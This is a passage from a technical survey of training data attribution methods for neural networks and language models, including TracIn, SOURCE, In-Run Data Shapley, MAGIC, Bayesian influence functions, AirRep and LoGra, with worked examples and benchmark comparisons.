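The 1 gets a substantial score because it moved θ towards 5, even though the later steps would have covered nearly all of that distance without it. TracIn measures how much each example contributed to progress during training, not how the final model would differ without that example. This partly explains its low LDS in the 2023 tests of TRAK, since the LDS measures the effects of removing training examples.

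Pruthi and colleagues prefer TracIn to leave-one-out scores when the training data contain copies of an example, because TracIn can still give credit to each copy. TracIn tends to give misclassified examples large scores on many queries, since their gradients are large. Pruthi and colleagues filtered out such examples before showing some of their results.

### SOURCE

Unrolled differentiation accounts for the later steps that TracIn ignores. If step k uses example z_m, slightly increasing the example's weight makes that step move the parameters a little further along −∇L(z_m, θₖ). Each later step t multiplies this extra displacement by I − ηₜHₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian on that step's batch. In the one-number model, every later step halves this displacement, so the 1's initial push of 0.5 shrinks to 0.125 by the end of training.

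An exact calculation needs the parameters from every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, knew of no model with more than 300,000 parameters on which anyone had done it. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the Hessian H, the example's gradient g and the learning rate η as constant within each one. For a segment of K steps, this gives two matrix formulas:

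r = (I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g

S = exp(−ηKH)

The vector r is the example's effect on the parameters by the end of the segment, up to sign and a factor of N. The matrix S is the part of any earlier displacement that survives the segment. With L segments, the score is

score(z_m, z_q) = ∇L(z_q, θ_T)ᵀ Σ_ℓ S_L ⋯ S_{ℓ+1} r_ℓ

where θ_T is the final parameters. As with an influence function, dividing the score by N and reversing its sign predicts the effect of removal. The next table shows what the formulas do along a single direction when ηK = 10, for example after 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

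| Curvature | Undamped influence function multiplies g by | SOURCE multiplies g by | Share surviving another such segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.32 | 37% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.005% |

When the curvature is low, the influence function predicts how far the parameters would move if training continued forever. SOURCE accounts for training having stopped after 100 steps. The result resembles ordinary damping with λ = 1/(ηK), here 0.1, so SOURCE also gives a reason for damping and a way to choose λ without tuning.

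When a developer pretrains a model on one dataset and fine-tunes it on another, SOURCE can treat each stage as a segment. A pretraining example's score is then ∇L(z_q, θ_T)ᵀ S₂r₁. SOURCE connects the two stages using the actual length and learning rate of fine-tuning, whereas the multi-stage influence function of Bao and colleagues needed a penalty that was not part of the actual training.

SOURCE estimates the average effect of an example that could appear anywhere in its segment, so it distinguishes early data from late data but ignores the order within a segment. Bae and colleagues saved six checkpoints, grouped them into three segments, and used EK-FAC for the curvature. This takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment first, which reduces the factor to three.

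SOURCE had a higher LDS than TRAK, TracIn and EK-FAC when each method used one training run, on tasks that included a GPT-2 language model with about 120 million parameters. With ten runs per method, another method scored higher only on CIFAR-10. SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the assumptions of influence functions fail. On two tasks in which Bae and colleagues corrupted some of the data and stopped training after three epochs, influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. SOURCE also did well when they trained models on two datasets in turn and estimated the influence of the first. All the methods' correlations dropped sharply when only one example was removed, which probably reflects noise in the retrained models as much as errors in the scores.

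### In-Run Data Shapley

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) applies the Shapley value to each training step rather than to the whole run. For a given step, the value of a subset of the batch is how much the query's loss would fall if the step used only that subset's gradients. An example's score is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps.

With a straight-line approximation to the loss, the examples' effects in a step simply add up. Each example's Shapley value is then

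ηₜ ∇L(z_q, θₜ)ᵀ ∇L(z_m, θₜ)

with the batch size absorbed into the learning rate and the sign set so that helpful examples score positive. This is TracIn computed at every step, so the Shapley value provides a new justification for the score but doesn't change it.

A second-order version subtracts

½ηₜ² ∇L(z_m, θₜ)ᵀ H_q Σ ∇L(z, θₜ)

where H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss and the sum runs over the batch. Suppose the one-number model is at θ = 0, the query is 5, the batch contains two copies of 6, and the learning rate is 0.25. The first-order formula gives each copy 7.5, a total of 15. The correction lowers each score to 5.25, and their total of 10.5 is exactly how far the query's loss falls. On GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found errors in a step's estimated effect of generally less than 10% with the first-order version and less than 4% with the second-order one.

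Both versions run during training, and neither needs to store a separate gradient for each example. For two tokens with activations a and a′ and output gradients δ and δ′, the dot product of their gradients for a weight matrix is (a·a′)(δ·δ′). For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, this takes about 20,000 multiplications instead of 67 million. With enough GPU memory, the first-order version is about as fast as ordinary training.

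The developer only has to keep a running total for each example, but must choose the queries before training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) identifies this as a key limitation. Someone investigating an unexpected answer from a finished model would have to repeat the training run. The method also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) develops a version for Adam.

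Wang and colleagues used In-Run Data Shapley to study the pretraining of GPT-2 on the Pile, a public collection of text. About 16% of the corpora they scored had negative values, even though the Pile's creators had already filtered the data. Removing the negative data and retraining made the model learn faster and perform better. General text contributed most early in training, and text related to the query contributed most later. Training passages still contributed when the query was a complete rewrite on the same topic, which Wang and colleagues consider relevant to paying copyright holders.

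These scores still measure how much each example contributed to progress in the actual run. They evaluate every step at the parameters that run had reached, so they don't account for how the rest of training would have changed without the example. The improvement after filtering is good evidence that the scores identify harmful data, but it doesn't show that they predict the effect of removing a particular document.

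### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom differentiate the actual training run, without segments or an approximate Hessian. They give each training example a weight wᵢ, which multiplies its loss whenever it appears in a batch. A weight of 1 is normal training, and a weight of 0 removes the example. With all the randomness in training fixed, the query's output is an ordinary function f(w) of these weights. For any set of removed examples, MAGIC predicts

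f(after removal) ≈ f(all weights 1) − sum over removed examples of ∂f/∂wᵢ

The derivative ∂f/∂wᵢ is a metagradient, the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training. It is also an influence function, but for the actual training run rather than an idealised minimum.

The algorithm for computing it is REPLAY, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues presented in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). It works backwards from the end of training:

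1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to the final state, which consists of the parameters and any running averages the optimiser keeps.
2. Go back one step and compute how the weights of the examples in that step's batch affected the output through the step.
3. Carry the gradient back through the step to the previous state.
4. Repeat until the first step, adding up each example's contributions.

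In the one-number model with the order 1, 2, 6, the query's output rises by 1.375 per unit of θ at the end of training. The last step moves θ by 2.375 towards the 6, so the 6's score is 1.375 × 2.375 = 3.27. Carrying the gradient back through this step halves it to 0.6875. The 2 moved θ by 0.75, so its score is 0.6875 × 0.75 = 0.52. After another halving, the 1's score is 0.17. The actual effects of skipping the 6, the 2 or the 1 are 6.09, 0.59 and 0.18. MAGIC is accurate for the two small effects but much too low for the large one, because it extrapolates linearly from the original weights.

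A single backward pass scores every training example for one query. But it needs the states in reverse order, and storing them all is impractical. With Adam, each state holds three numbers per parameter. At four bytes per number, one state of a 2-billion-parameter model takes 24 gigabytes, and a thousand states take 24 terabytes.

REPLAY instead divides the run into k segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment, which reproduces the same states only because training is deterministic, and divides it again, continuing until it has a short stretch of consecutive states. It works backwards through these, deletes them and moves on to the stretch before. This requires storing about k·log_k(T) states and running training 1 + log_k(T) times, where T is the number of steps. For a thousand steps and k = 10, that is about 30 states and four runs.

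The derivative is useful only if small changes in the weights have regular effects. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often produce infinite metagradients. To check a routine, they train three models, changing the training data by 0, h and 2h, where h is small. They then compare how the parameters move from the first model to the second with how they move from the second to the third. In a smooth routine, most of the movement continues in the same direction.

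Several changes made an image classifier smoother, including widening the network, normalising values before each nonlinear function rather than after it, and scaling down the final layer's output. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly. In the language-model experiments, Ilyas and Engstrom changed Adam, which divides each step by the square root of v, a running average of squared gradients. The slope of √v grows rapidly as v approaches zero, reaching 500,000 at v = 10⁻¹². Adding 10⁻⁶ inside the square root lowers it to 500. Starting from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps also helps, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data from those steps.

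Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by dropping random subsets of the data and retraining with the same starting parameters and data order. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images dropped, MAGIC's predicted losses had an average rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, whereas the other methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude. Its accuracy fell somewhat when they dropped more data, up to 20%, because the straight-line approximation is less accurate over larger changes.

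These were the best predictions of removal effects that anyone had reported for networks of this kind, but part of their advantage over TRAK and EK-FAC comes from the test. It fixes the randomness in training, which removes the noise that limits other LDS results, and it measures effects on one specific run, while TRAK and EK-FAC estimate the average over runs. The Gemma experiment covers only instruction tuning, in which Ilyas and Engstrom trained a small set of added weights on about 270,000 examples, so it provides no evidence about Gemma's pretraining data. Removing random subsets is also an easier test than removing the highest-scoring documents, whose combined effect may be too large for a linear approximation to predict accurately.

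MAGIC replays training for each query, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. A single query on CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes on an A100 GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. However, additional queries add little to the computation TRAK and EK-FAC need, while MAGIC's grows in proportion to the number of queries. For the 1.38-billion-parameter model from the STRIDE tests, which takes roughly 105 GPU-hours to train, one query would need about 300 to 500 GPU-hours. Differentiating through training also requires higher numerical precision than ordinary training, and as of 2025 it couldn't use some of the software that speeds up ordinary training.

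### Sharing replays between queries

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, September 2026) introduced two ways to score many queries with fewer replays. REPLAY starts from the gradient of one query's output, but it can also start from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients. Because differentiation is linear, the result is the same weighted sum of those queries' scores.

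Suppose two training examples have true scores of (3, 1) for one query and (1, 2) for another. One replay of the two queries' summed gradients gives (4, 3). Chen and colleagues then run a forward calculation through training that gives the dot product of (4, 3) with each query's true scores, without computing those scores. The dot products are 15 and 10. Dividing them by 4² + 3² = 25 gives 0.6 and 0.4, the multiples of (4, 3) that come closest to each query's true scores. The estimated scores are (2.4, 1.8) and (1.6, 1.2).

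The estimate for the second query ranks the examples in the wrong order because a single replay can only produce multiples of one pattern of scores. With B replays, each query's scores are a mixture of B patterns, so the choice of combinations matters.

MAGE chooses combinations that capture as much of the variation in the queries' gradients as possible. This minimises the total squared error in the scores, but queries with large scores dominate that total. On the language model Chen and colleagues studied, the overall size of the scores varied between queries by more than seven orders of magnitude. SPELL first uses estimates from earlier replays to scale the queries to roughly equal size, so that each counts equally, as it does in the LDS.

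They tested both methods on a 92-million-parameter model that they had pretrained on short children's stories and then fine-tuned on 2,048 more passages. The scores cover only the fine-tuning passages. The table shows the LDS over 500 queries when 1% of the passages are removed.

| Method | 50 replays | 100 replays |
|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 0.393 | 0.545 |
| Random combinations | 0.319 | 0.454 |
| MAGE | 0.298 | 0.434 |
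| Replaying individual queries | 0.268 | 0.412 |
| MAGIC, one replay for each of 500 queries | 0.995 | 0.995 |

SPELL reaches about 40% of MAGIC's LDS with a tenth of the replays. MAGE has a lower LDS than random combinations, although it has the lowest squared error of any practical method. With 300 replays for 600 queries, MAGE's LDS was 1.00 on the quarter of queries with the largest scores and 0.43 on the quarter with the smallest, compared with 0.86 and 0.69 for SPELL. The length of a query's gradient at the end of training predicts the size of its scores almost perfectly, so a researcher can estimate how much score sizes vary across queries before choosing a method.

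Chen and colleagues didn't compare SPELL with TRAK or EK-FAC. Someone with only a few important queries would do better to use the replays on those queries individually, which gives nearly exact answers.

### Where the errors come from

MAGIC differentiates through whatever optimiser the developer used, but many methods that need less compute assume plain stochastic gradient descent. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues measured how much this mismatch matters. For ground truth, they left one example out of one training step, reran the later steps, and measured how the final model changed.

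They trained their models with AdamW, a version of Adam that is standard for language models. AdamW divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradients. If one parameter's gradients are usually around 1 and another's around 0.01, plain gradient descent moves the first parameter about 100 times as far as the second, while AdamW moves both about equally. AdamW also averages gradients over time, so an example also affects later steps. A formula derived for plain gradient descent accounts for neither effect.

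Deng and colleagues derived a corrected method, AdamW-influence, which tracks how a change spreads through the parameters and both of AdamW's running averages. The table gives rank correlations with the ground truth.

| Model | Learning rate | Assuming gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
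| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped in every case but needed about three times the memory and computation. Even with it, the scores were poor at high learning rates. They were also worse for examples that appeared earlier in training, because errors build up over the remaining steps. For examples used just before the end of training, the ranking within a batch was nearly perfect at every learning rate tested on two small networks.

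Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the straight-line approximation. But their method also replaces each step's Hessian with products of training gradients, and their error measure doesn't separate the two sources. For Llama, they also reduced the computation by keeping only ten random sets of 256 parameters each, out of about a billion. Some of the low correlations could come from these shortcuts rather than from following the training run. They didn't test MAGIC, which uses neither shortcut.

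Their formula estimates the error in an individual score without retraining. On the two small networks, its estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors in the predicted parameters, so a researcher could use it to identify which scores to trust less.

When choosing training data, a developer can score candidates by their predicted effect on the validation loss K steps later, instead of at the end of training. A larger K captures more of an example's effect but accumulates more error. On a small digit classifier, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Deng and colleagues recommend matching the formula to the optimiser and tuning K together with the learning rate. In the four settings they tested, selecting data during training with a K of 2 to 10 worked at least as well as scoring the whole run and retraining on the best examples.

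## Can examples be scored without estimating curvature?

The inverse curvature matrix is the hardest part of an influence function to compute. MAGIC avoids it, but only by replaying training for every query. Several other approaches need neither the matrix nor the replay. They compare each training example directly with the query, sample models close to the trained one, train the model briefly on its own output, or train a small second model to predict the scores.

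### Similar gradients

Removing the inverse matrix from the influence function leaves a dot product of two gradients:

score(z_m, z_q) = ∇L(z_q, θ)ᵀ ∇L(z_m, θ)

This multiplied by a learning rate is the TracIn score for a single checkpoint. The score estimates the counterfactual effect of taking one extra training step on an example, rather than of removing the example from the training data. Computing it takes one gradient per training example and no preparation.

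The dot product favours training examples with large gradients, because it equals the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the query's gradient is (3, 4). A training example identical to the query has the same gradient and scores 25, but one with gradient (30, 0) scores 90, even though its gradient points in a rather different direction. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, used training images from CIFAR-10 as queries, so every query had an exact copy in the training set. TracIn ranked the copy first at most 6% of the time.

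Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine, which is 1 for the copy and 0.6 for the other example. This discards the length of the training gradient, which helps determine how much training on the example would change the model. A passage that the model already predicts almost perfectly has a gradient close to zero, so training on it would change very little, yet its cosine with the query can still be close to 1. The cosine therefore ranks examples without estimating the size of their effects.

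LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, uses the cosine so that the length of an answer doesn't decide its rank. Its developers took a high cosine as a sign that two examples call for the same reasoning skills. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting the questions of five benchmarks into seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and JSON (a structured data format). The cosine was about 0.4 (after a correction for noise) between different benchmarks in the same format, and about zero between the same questions in different formats. This pattern held for models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and was present from the earliest pretraining checkpoints. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the data LESS selected for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, as in the pool it selected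 from.

A match in format isn't necessarily a mistake, since Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on the right format often raises benchmark scores. The cosine can also reflect the task. In *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, Isonuma and Titov (2024) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on four small datasets. Each combined a relevant or irrelevant task with either the query's answer format or a different one. When they retrained without each dataset in turn, they found that the two with the relevant task mattered most. The cosine ranked all four correctly in both versions of the experiment, while the dot product did so in neither. Format may have mattered less than in Kim and colleagues' tests because the formats were more alike, with answers given in digits instead of words, for example.

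### Similar hidden states and shared words

Another option is to compare a model's hidden states, the activations inside it as it reads a text. If h(z) is the final layer's activation vector at the last token of z, the score is

score(z_m, z_q) = h(z_q)ᵀ h(z_m)

Training examples can be scored by how similar the model's representation of each one is to its representation of the output, which takes one forward pass per example. A high score means that the model represents the two texts similarly, but it is only an assumption that the example therefore influenced the output. If a separate text-embedding model supplies the vectors, the scores don't depend on the model under study.

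BM25 also ignores the model and compares only words. The score of a document d is a sum over the query's words t:

BM25 = Σₜ weight(t) × c(k + 1) / (c + k(1 − b + b·|d|/average length))

Here c is the number of times t occurs in the document, and |d| is the document's length. The weight is larger for rare words, as in the filter that Grosse and colleagues used. The settings k and b are usually about 1.2 and 0.75. With these settings, in a document of average length, a word that occurs once gets its full weight, a word that occurs three times gets 1.57 times its weight, and no word gets more than 2.2 times its weight. In a document twice as long, a word that occurs once gets only 0.71 times its weight. A search engine can compute the score from an index of words, without a GPU. A high BM25 score is evidence that a document resembles the query, but not that the document affected the model.

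*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) compared these methods on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. The task was to find 66 toxic examples in a pool of about 10,000 chat examples, using other toxic examples as queries. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for two such pools. The area is 1 if all the toxic examples are ranked first and about 0.007 if the order is random.

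| Method | First pool | Second pool | Seconds, first pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 0.659 | 0.758 | 4,801 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.631 | 0.689 | 1,373 |
| Text embedding | 0.544 | 0.554 | 126 |
| Hidden states | 0.404 | 0.422 | 230 |
| BM25 | 0.292 | 0.295 | – |
| DataInf | 0.152 | 0.176 | 5,037 |

The separate text embedding did better than the model's own hidden states. DataInf, which uses a fast approximation of the inverse Hessian, did worse than BM25, so a method with a poor curvature estimate can do worse than one that doesn't estimate curvature at all. But a method can score well on this test by finding toxic text, whether or not that text influenced the model.

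The ranking of examples also depends heavily on the method. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned for five tasks, and found a negligible rank correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based scores. They advise against using one kind of method to filter candidates for another, which Grosse and colleagues did with BM25.

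Schoenegger and Roth also trained a simple predictor to guess, from one method's scores, which of two examples another method would rank higher. It did well when the two methods were gradient similarity and influence functions, although their scores had almost no rank correlation on average. They interpret this as agreement on individual comparisons. But the predictor has a single weight, fitted separately for each query, so it can essentially only keep the first method's order or reverse it. More likely, the two methods' orders agree for some queries and are roughly opposite for others.

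### Bayesian influence functions

The Bayesian influence function keeps the correction for the rest of the training data but obtains it by sampling models instead of inverting a matrix. It starts from a probability distribution over models near the trained parameters θ*, in which models with a lower training loss are more likely:

p(w) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ βᵢ L(zᵢ, w) − (γ/2) ‖w − θ*‖²)

Every weight βᵢ is normally 1. The last term keeps the models close to θ* and has the same role as damping. Raising β_m makes models that predict z_m well more likely, which changes the average output. Differentiating that average brings down a factor of −L(z_m, w), and the normalising constant turns the result into a covariance. With the sign convention used so far, the score is

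score(z_m, z_q) = Cov[L(z_m, w), L(z_q, w)]

It is positive if sampled models that do better on the example also tend to do better on the query.

The covariance still depends implicitly on the inverse Hessian, because the sampled models spread out more in directions where the training loss curves gently, and those directions contribute more to the covariance. In the one-number model with training points 1, 2 and 6, and with γ = 0, the distribution is normal with mean 3 and variance 1/3. The covariance between the losses on the 6 and on the query 5 is 2.06. Of this, 2 matches the influence function's estimate, and 0.06 comes from the curvature of the two individual losses. The true effect of removing the 6 was 4.125, so sampling doesn't fix the error from treating removal as a tiny change.

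The sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which repeats the step

w ← w − (ε/2) [s × (average gradient on a random batch) + γ(w − θ*)] + noise

The noise has variance ε, and s sets how strongly the training loss constrains the models. After each step, a program records the model's loss on every training example and query. Each score is the covariance between the recorded losses of a training example and those of a query. In theory s equals the number of training examples, but *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* tunes it in its experiments, using values from 10 to 2,000, so the sampled distribution isn't quite the one in the derivation.

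*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* compared the running times of its method and EK-FAC on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The task was to score 400 sequences against 18 queries, and the Bayesian method used 2,000 sampled models. On the largest models, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC. Much of EK-FAC's time went into fitting its matrices to a million text samples, which a researcher has to do only once per model. EK-FAC is faster for a large corpus, because running 2,000 sampled models on a training example takes about as much computation as 670 gradients, while EK-FAC needs only one gradient. The paper's presentation at the 2026 ICLR conference gave about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens as the Bayesian method's current limits.

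Sampling works well for small sets of candidates and can score every pair of tokens at once. On Pythia-2.8B, these scores linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three".

The Bayesian influence function is meant to estimate a counterfactual effect, averaged over models near the trained one. On CIFAR-10 image classifiers, its LDS was about the same as EK-FAC's. On a 14-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, its score was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the plain gradient dot product. The 0.110 was its best result from a wide search over settings, and the researchers attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling language models. Their formula correlates predictions with results across queries for each subset, rather than across subsets for each query, so these numbers aren't comparable with other LDS results.

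### Training the model on its own output

Because the Hessian is symmetric, an influence function gives the same value if the query and the training example are swapped. To a first approximation, training on the query changes the example's loss as much as training on the example changes the query's loss. Ko and colleagues call the general form of this idea the mirrored influence hypothesis. Researchers can use it to replace each training example's gradient computation with a forward pass. Grosse and colleagues relied on the same symmetry when they measured the effect of erasing single tokens.

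Ko and colleagues' method takes a few steps of gradient ascent on the query, which make the model worse at it, and then measures how much each training example's loss has risen. In the CIFAR-10 test with exact copies, it ranked the copy first every time. A single tiny step would have given the same ranking as the gradient dot product, so the improvement probably comes from changing the model too much for a linear approximation to describe.

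Isonuma and Titov used this approach to score whole datasets. They pretrained a 125-million-parameter model on eight corpora, made it unlearn a set of toxic, biased or false texts, and recorded the rise in loss on each corpus. These scores correlated at 0.28 to 0.81 with the results of retraining without each corpus, compared with −0.40 to 0.52 for the gradient cosine. The comparison is rough because there were only eight corpora. The results also depend on the optimiser, as replacing Adam with plain gradient ascent changed the correlation on the toxic texts from 0.38 to −0.10.

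Unlearning can also damage the model's other knowledge. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) limits this damage by penalizing changes to important parameters, and *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) replaces the penalty with continued training on the original data.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, applied the idea to sentences and longer passages that a language model had generated. Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model and trains one on the generated text and the other against it, for ten steps each. If θ₋ and θ₊ are the resulting parameters, the score is

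score(z_m, z_q) = |L(z_m, θ₋) − L(z_m, θ₊)|

DABGO does use a crude estimate of curvature. It divides each parameter's step by that parameter's average squared gradient on the training data, so the parameters that matter most for other text change less.

The one-number model shows what the score measures. In the table, θ moves from 3 either to 3.2, towards the query 5, or to 2.8, away from it.

| Training point | Loss at 3.2 | Loss at 2.8 | DABGO-style score | Influence function score |
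|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.42 | 1.62 | 0.80 | −4 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.40 | −2 |
| 6 | 3.92 | 5.12 | 1.20 | 6 |

Moving in both directions cancels the second-order part of the change, so the scores are exactly proportional to the size of the influence. But the absolute value discards the sign, so the 1 ranks second even though it pulls the model away from the query.

Berdoz and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia abstracts and on literary texts. For each generated text, they took one training step on the highest-ranked passages and measured how much the text's probability changed in either direction. With ten Wikipedia passages, the average change was 78% for DABGO, 57% for BM25 and 9% for random passages. With one passage, BM25 did better, at 159% compared with 134% for DABGO. This test suits DABGO because DABGO also relies on brief extra training and ignores the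 direction of the change.

Retraining gives better evidence that DABGO finds counterfactual effects. For each of four generated texts, Berdoz and colleagues removed the 20, 50 or 100 literary passages that DABGO ranked highest and trained a new model from scratch. This raised the loss on the generated text more than removing passages chosen by BM25, a text embedding or a gradient-based method. But the test covered only four texts and a corpus of 2 million tokens.

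DABGO runs both copies of the model on the entire corpus for every query. Two forward passes take about two-thirds as much computation as a gradient, but a gradient can be reused across queries, so DABGO needs more computation than gradient similarity when there are two or more queries.

### Encoders that learn to predict attribution

A learned encoder is a small neural network that turns each text into a vector. It is trained so that the dot product of two vectors predicts an attribution score. Most of the work happens in advance, and once the vectors of all the training examples are in an index, scoring a query takes only a vector search.

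Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, introduced AirRep, one of the methods in the STRIDE comparison. They started from a text-embedding model with 30 million parameters. To obtain labels, they fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter language model on each of 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples and measured its loss on held-out queries. For a query q and a subset S, AirRep predicts

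f(q, S) = Enc(q)ᵀ Σᵢ αᵢ Enc(zᵢ)

The weights αᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for examples whose vectors have a large positive or negative dot product with the query's. If subset S₁ lowered the query's loss more than S₂ did, the encoder trains on the loss

−w log σ(f(q, S₁) − f(q, S₂))

where σ is the logistic function. The factor w grows with the measured difference between the subsets, up to a limit, and is zero if the difference is too small to distinguish from noise.

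Like datamodels, AirRep learns from the results of actual training runs, but it can score texts that were in none of the training subsets. It is meant to rank subsets by their counterfactual effect, not to predict the size of that effect. The table gives the LDS for the half-billion-parameter model, averaged over four fine-tuning datasets.

| Method | LDS | Numbers stored per example |
|---|---|---|
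| AirRep | 0.262 | 384 |
| AirRep trained without the weights αᵢ | 0.198 | 384 |
| LoGRA | 0.185 | 18,432 |
| LESS | 0.162 | 8,196 |
| TracIn | 0.113 | 18,432 |
| Text embedding before AirRep's training | 0.077 | 384 |
| Hidden states | 0.039 | 896 |

Most of AirRep's lead over LoGRA comes from the weights αᵢ, which help predict the effect of a whole subset. AirRep's advantage may be smaller when ranking single documents, although Sun and colleagues report that training with the weights also improves the vectors themselves.

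Because AirRep needs preparation, it saves computation only when there are many examples to score. A version with just enough labels to match a compact version of LoGRA needed less total computation than LoGRA after about 475,000 examples. With 24 GPU-hours in total, it could score more than 100 million examples, while LoGRA could score about 2 million.

AirRep doesn't use the model under study to compute scores. An encoder trained on results from the half-billion-parameter model did about as well as the best gradient methods on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Leaving out the model under study saves a great deal of computation, but two models trained on the same data get identical scores for the same query and answer, even if only one of them would give that answer.

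Influcoder is trained on labels from gradients instead of training runs. Kachler and colleagues compute gradient cosines for a sample of text pairs on the target model and train an encoder to reproduce the ranking. In the toxicity test, preparation took four to six minutes and scoring about two, and Influcoder reached 0.646 and 0.714 on the two pools, slightly below LESS. Because it imitates the cosine, it ranks examples but does not estimate a counterfactual effect. Its accuracy drops sharply on kinds of text missing from its training data, so LESS or LoGRA is a better choice for a varied corpus.

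## How are gradient methods made affordable for large corpora?

Unlike learned encoders, gradient methods need a gradient for every training example. The table divides the resources these methods need into four parts and estimates each for an 8-billion-parameter model and 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, assuming each gradient is compressed to 65,536 numbers.

| Cost | How often | Example |
|---|---|---|
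| Fitting the curvature | once per model | 17 gigabytes for one 65,536 × 65,536 matrix at four bytes per number |
| Computing one gradient per training example | once per model and corpus | about 170 GPU-hours on the H100 assumed earlier |
| Storing the gradients | for as long as anyone wants to ask questions | 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per number |
| Answering a query | for every batch of queries | about four minutes to read the gradients at 5 gigabytes per second |

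Storing 10 million gradients, each compressed to 65,536 numbers of 2 bytes, takes about 1.3 terabytes. At full size, each gradient takes 16 gigabytes, and all 10 million take 160,000 terabytes. Grosse and colleagues avoided storing gradients by recomputing them for each batch of queries. Storing compressed gradients makes more sense for someone who expects to keep running queries.

### LoGra

Shrinking a gradient can take more work than computing it. An ordinary random projection from n numbers to k uses a random matrix with n × k entries and takes one multiplication per entry. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, and k = 4,096, that matrix has 275 billion entries. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), TRAK ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU when applied to billion-parameter models.

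Like K-FAC, LoGra uses the fact that each token's gradient is the product of an input vector a and an output gradient δ. It projects a and δ separately, to 64 numbers each in the large experiments, then multiplies the two short vectors and sums the results over all tokens. The two random matrices for the layer above together have only 1.3 million entries, and LoGra never has to hold the full gradient in memory.

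Projecting a and δ before multiplying them gives the same result as projecting the full gradient. For example, suppose a = (1, 2) and δ = (3, 1), and we project a to the sum of its entries and δ to the first entry minus the second. The projections are 3 and 2, and their product is 6. The full gradient has rows (3, 6) and (1, 2), and projecting it the same way also gives (3 + 6) − (1 + 2) = 6.

In code, LoGra adds three small layers beside each existing one. The middle layer starts at zero, so the model's outputs stay the same. The middle layer's gradient, which ordinary training software computes anyway, is the projected gradient. These gradients are short enough that LoGra can compute each layer's curvature matrix directly, without EK-FAC's assumptions about the matrix's structure.

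Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using a random sample of a billion tokens of web text. LoGra processed 4,696 tokens per second on one A100 GPU, a rate at which the full sample takes about 59 hours, and its stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. It then scored 79,000 pairs of queries and training sequences per second, about 6,500 times as many as EK-FAC, which scored 12.

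That ratio leaves out LoGra's 59 hours of preparation. Choe and colleagues estimate that for 256 queries, EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU-hours and LoGra about 61, including preparation, so the ratio is closer to 185. Even this overstates LoGra's advantage, because their EK-FAC set-up handled only four queries at a time and had to go through the data 64 times. The query batching that Grosse and colleagues used would avoid most of those passes.

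More queries add little to LoGra's running time. At the measured speeds, four queries take about 1.4 hours and 256 take about 1.8. In smaller tests with retrained models, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly more accurate than a gradient dot product.

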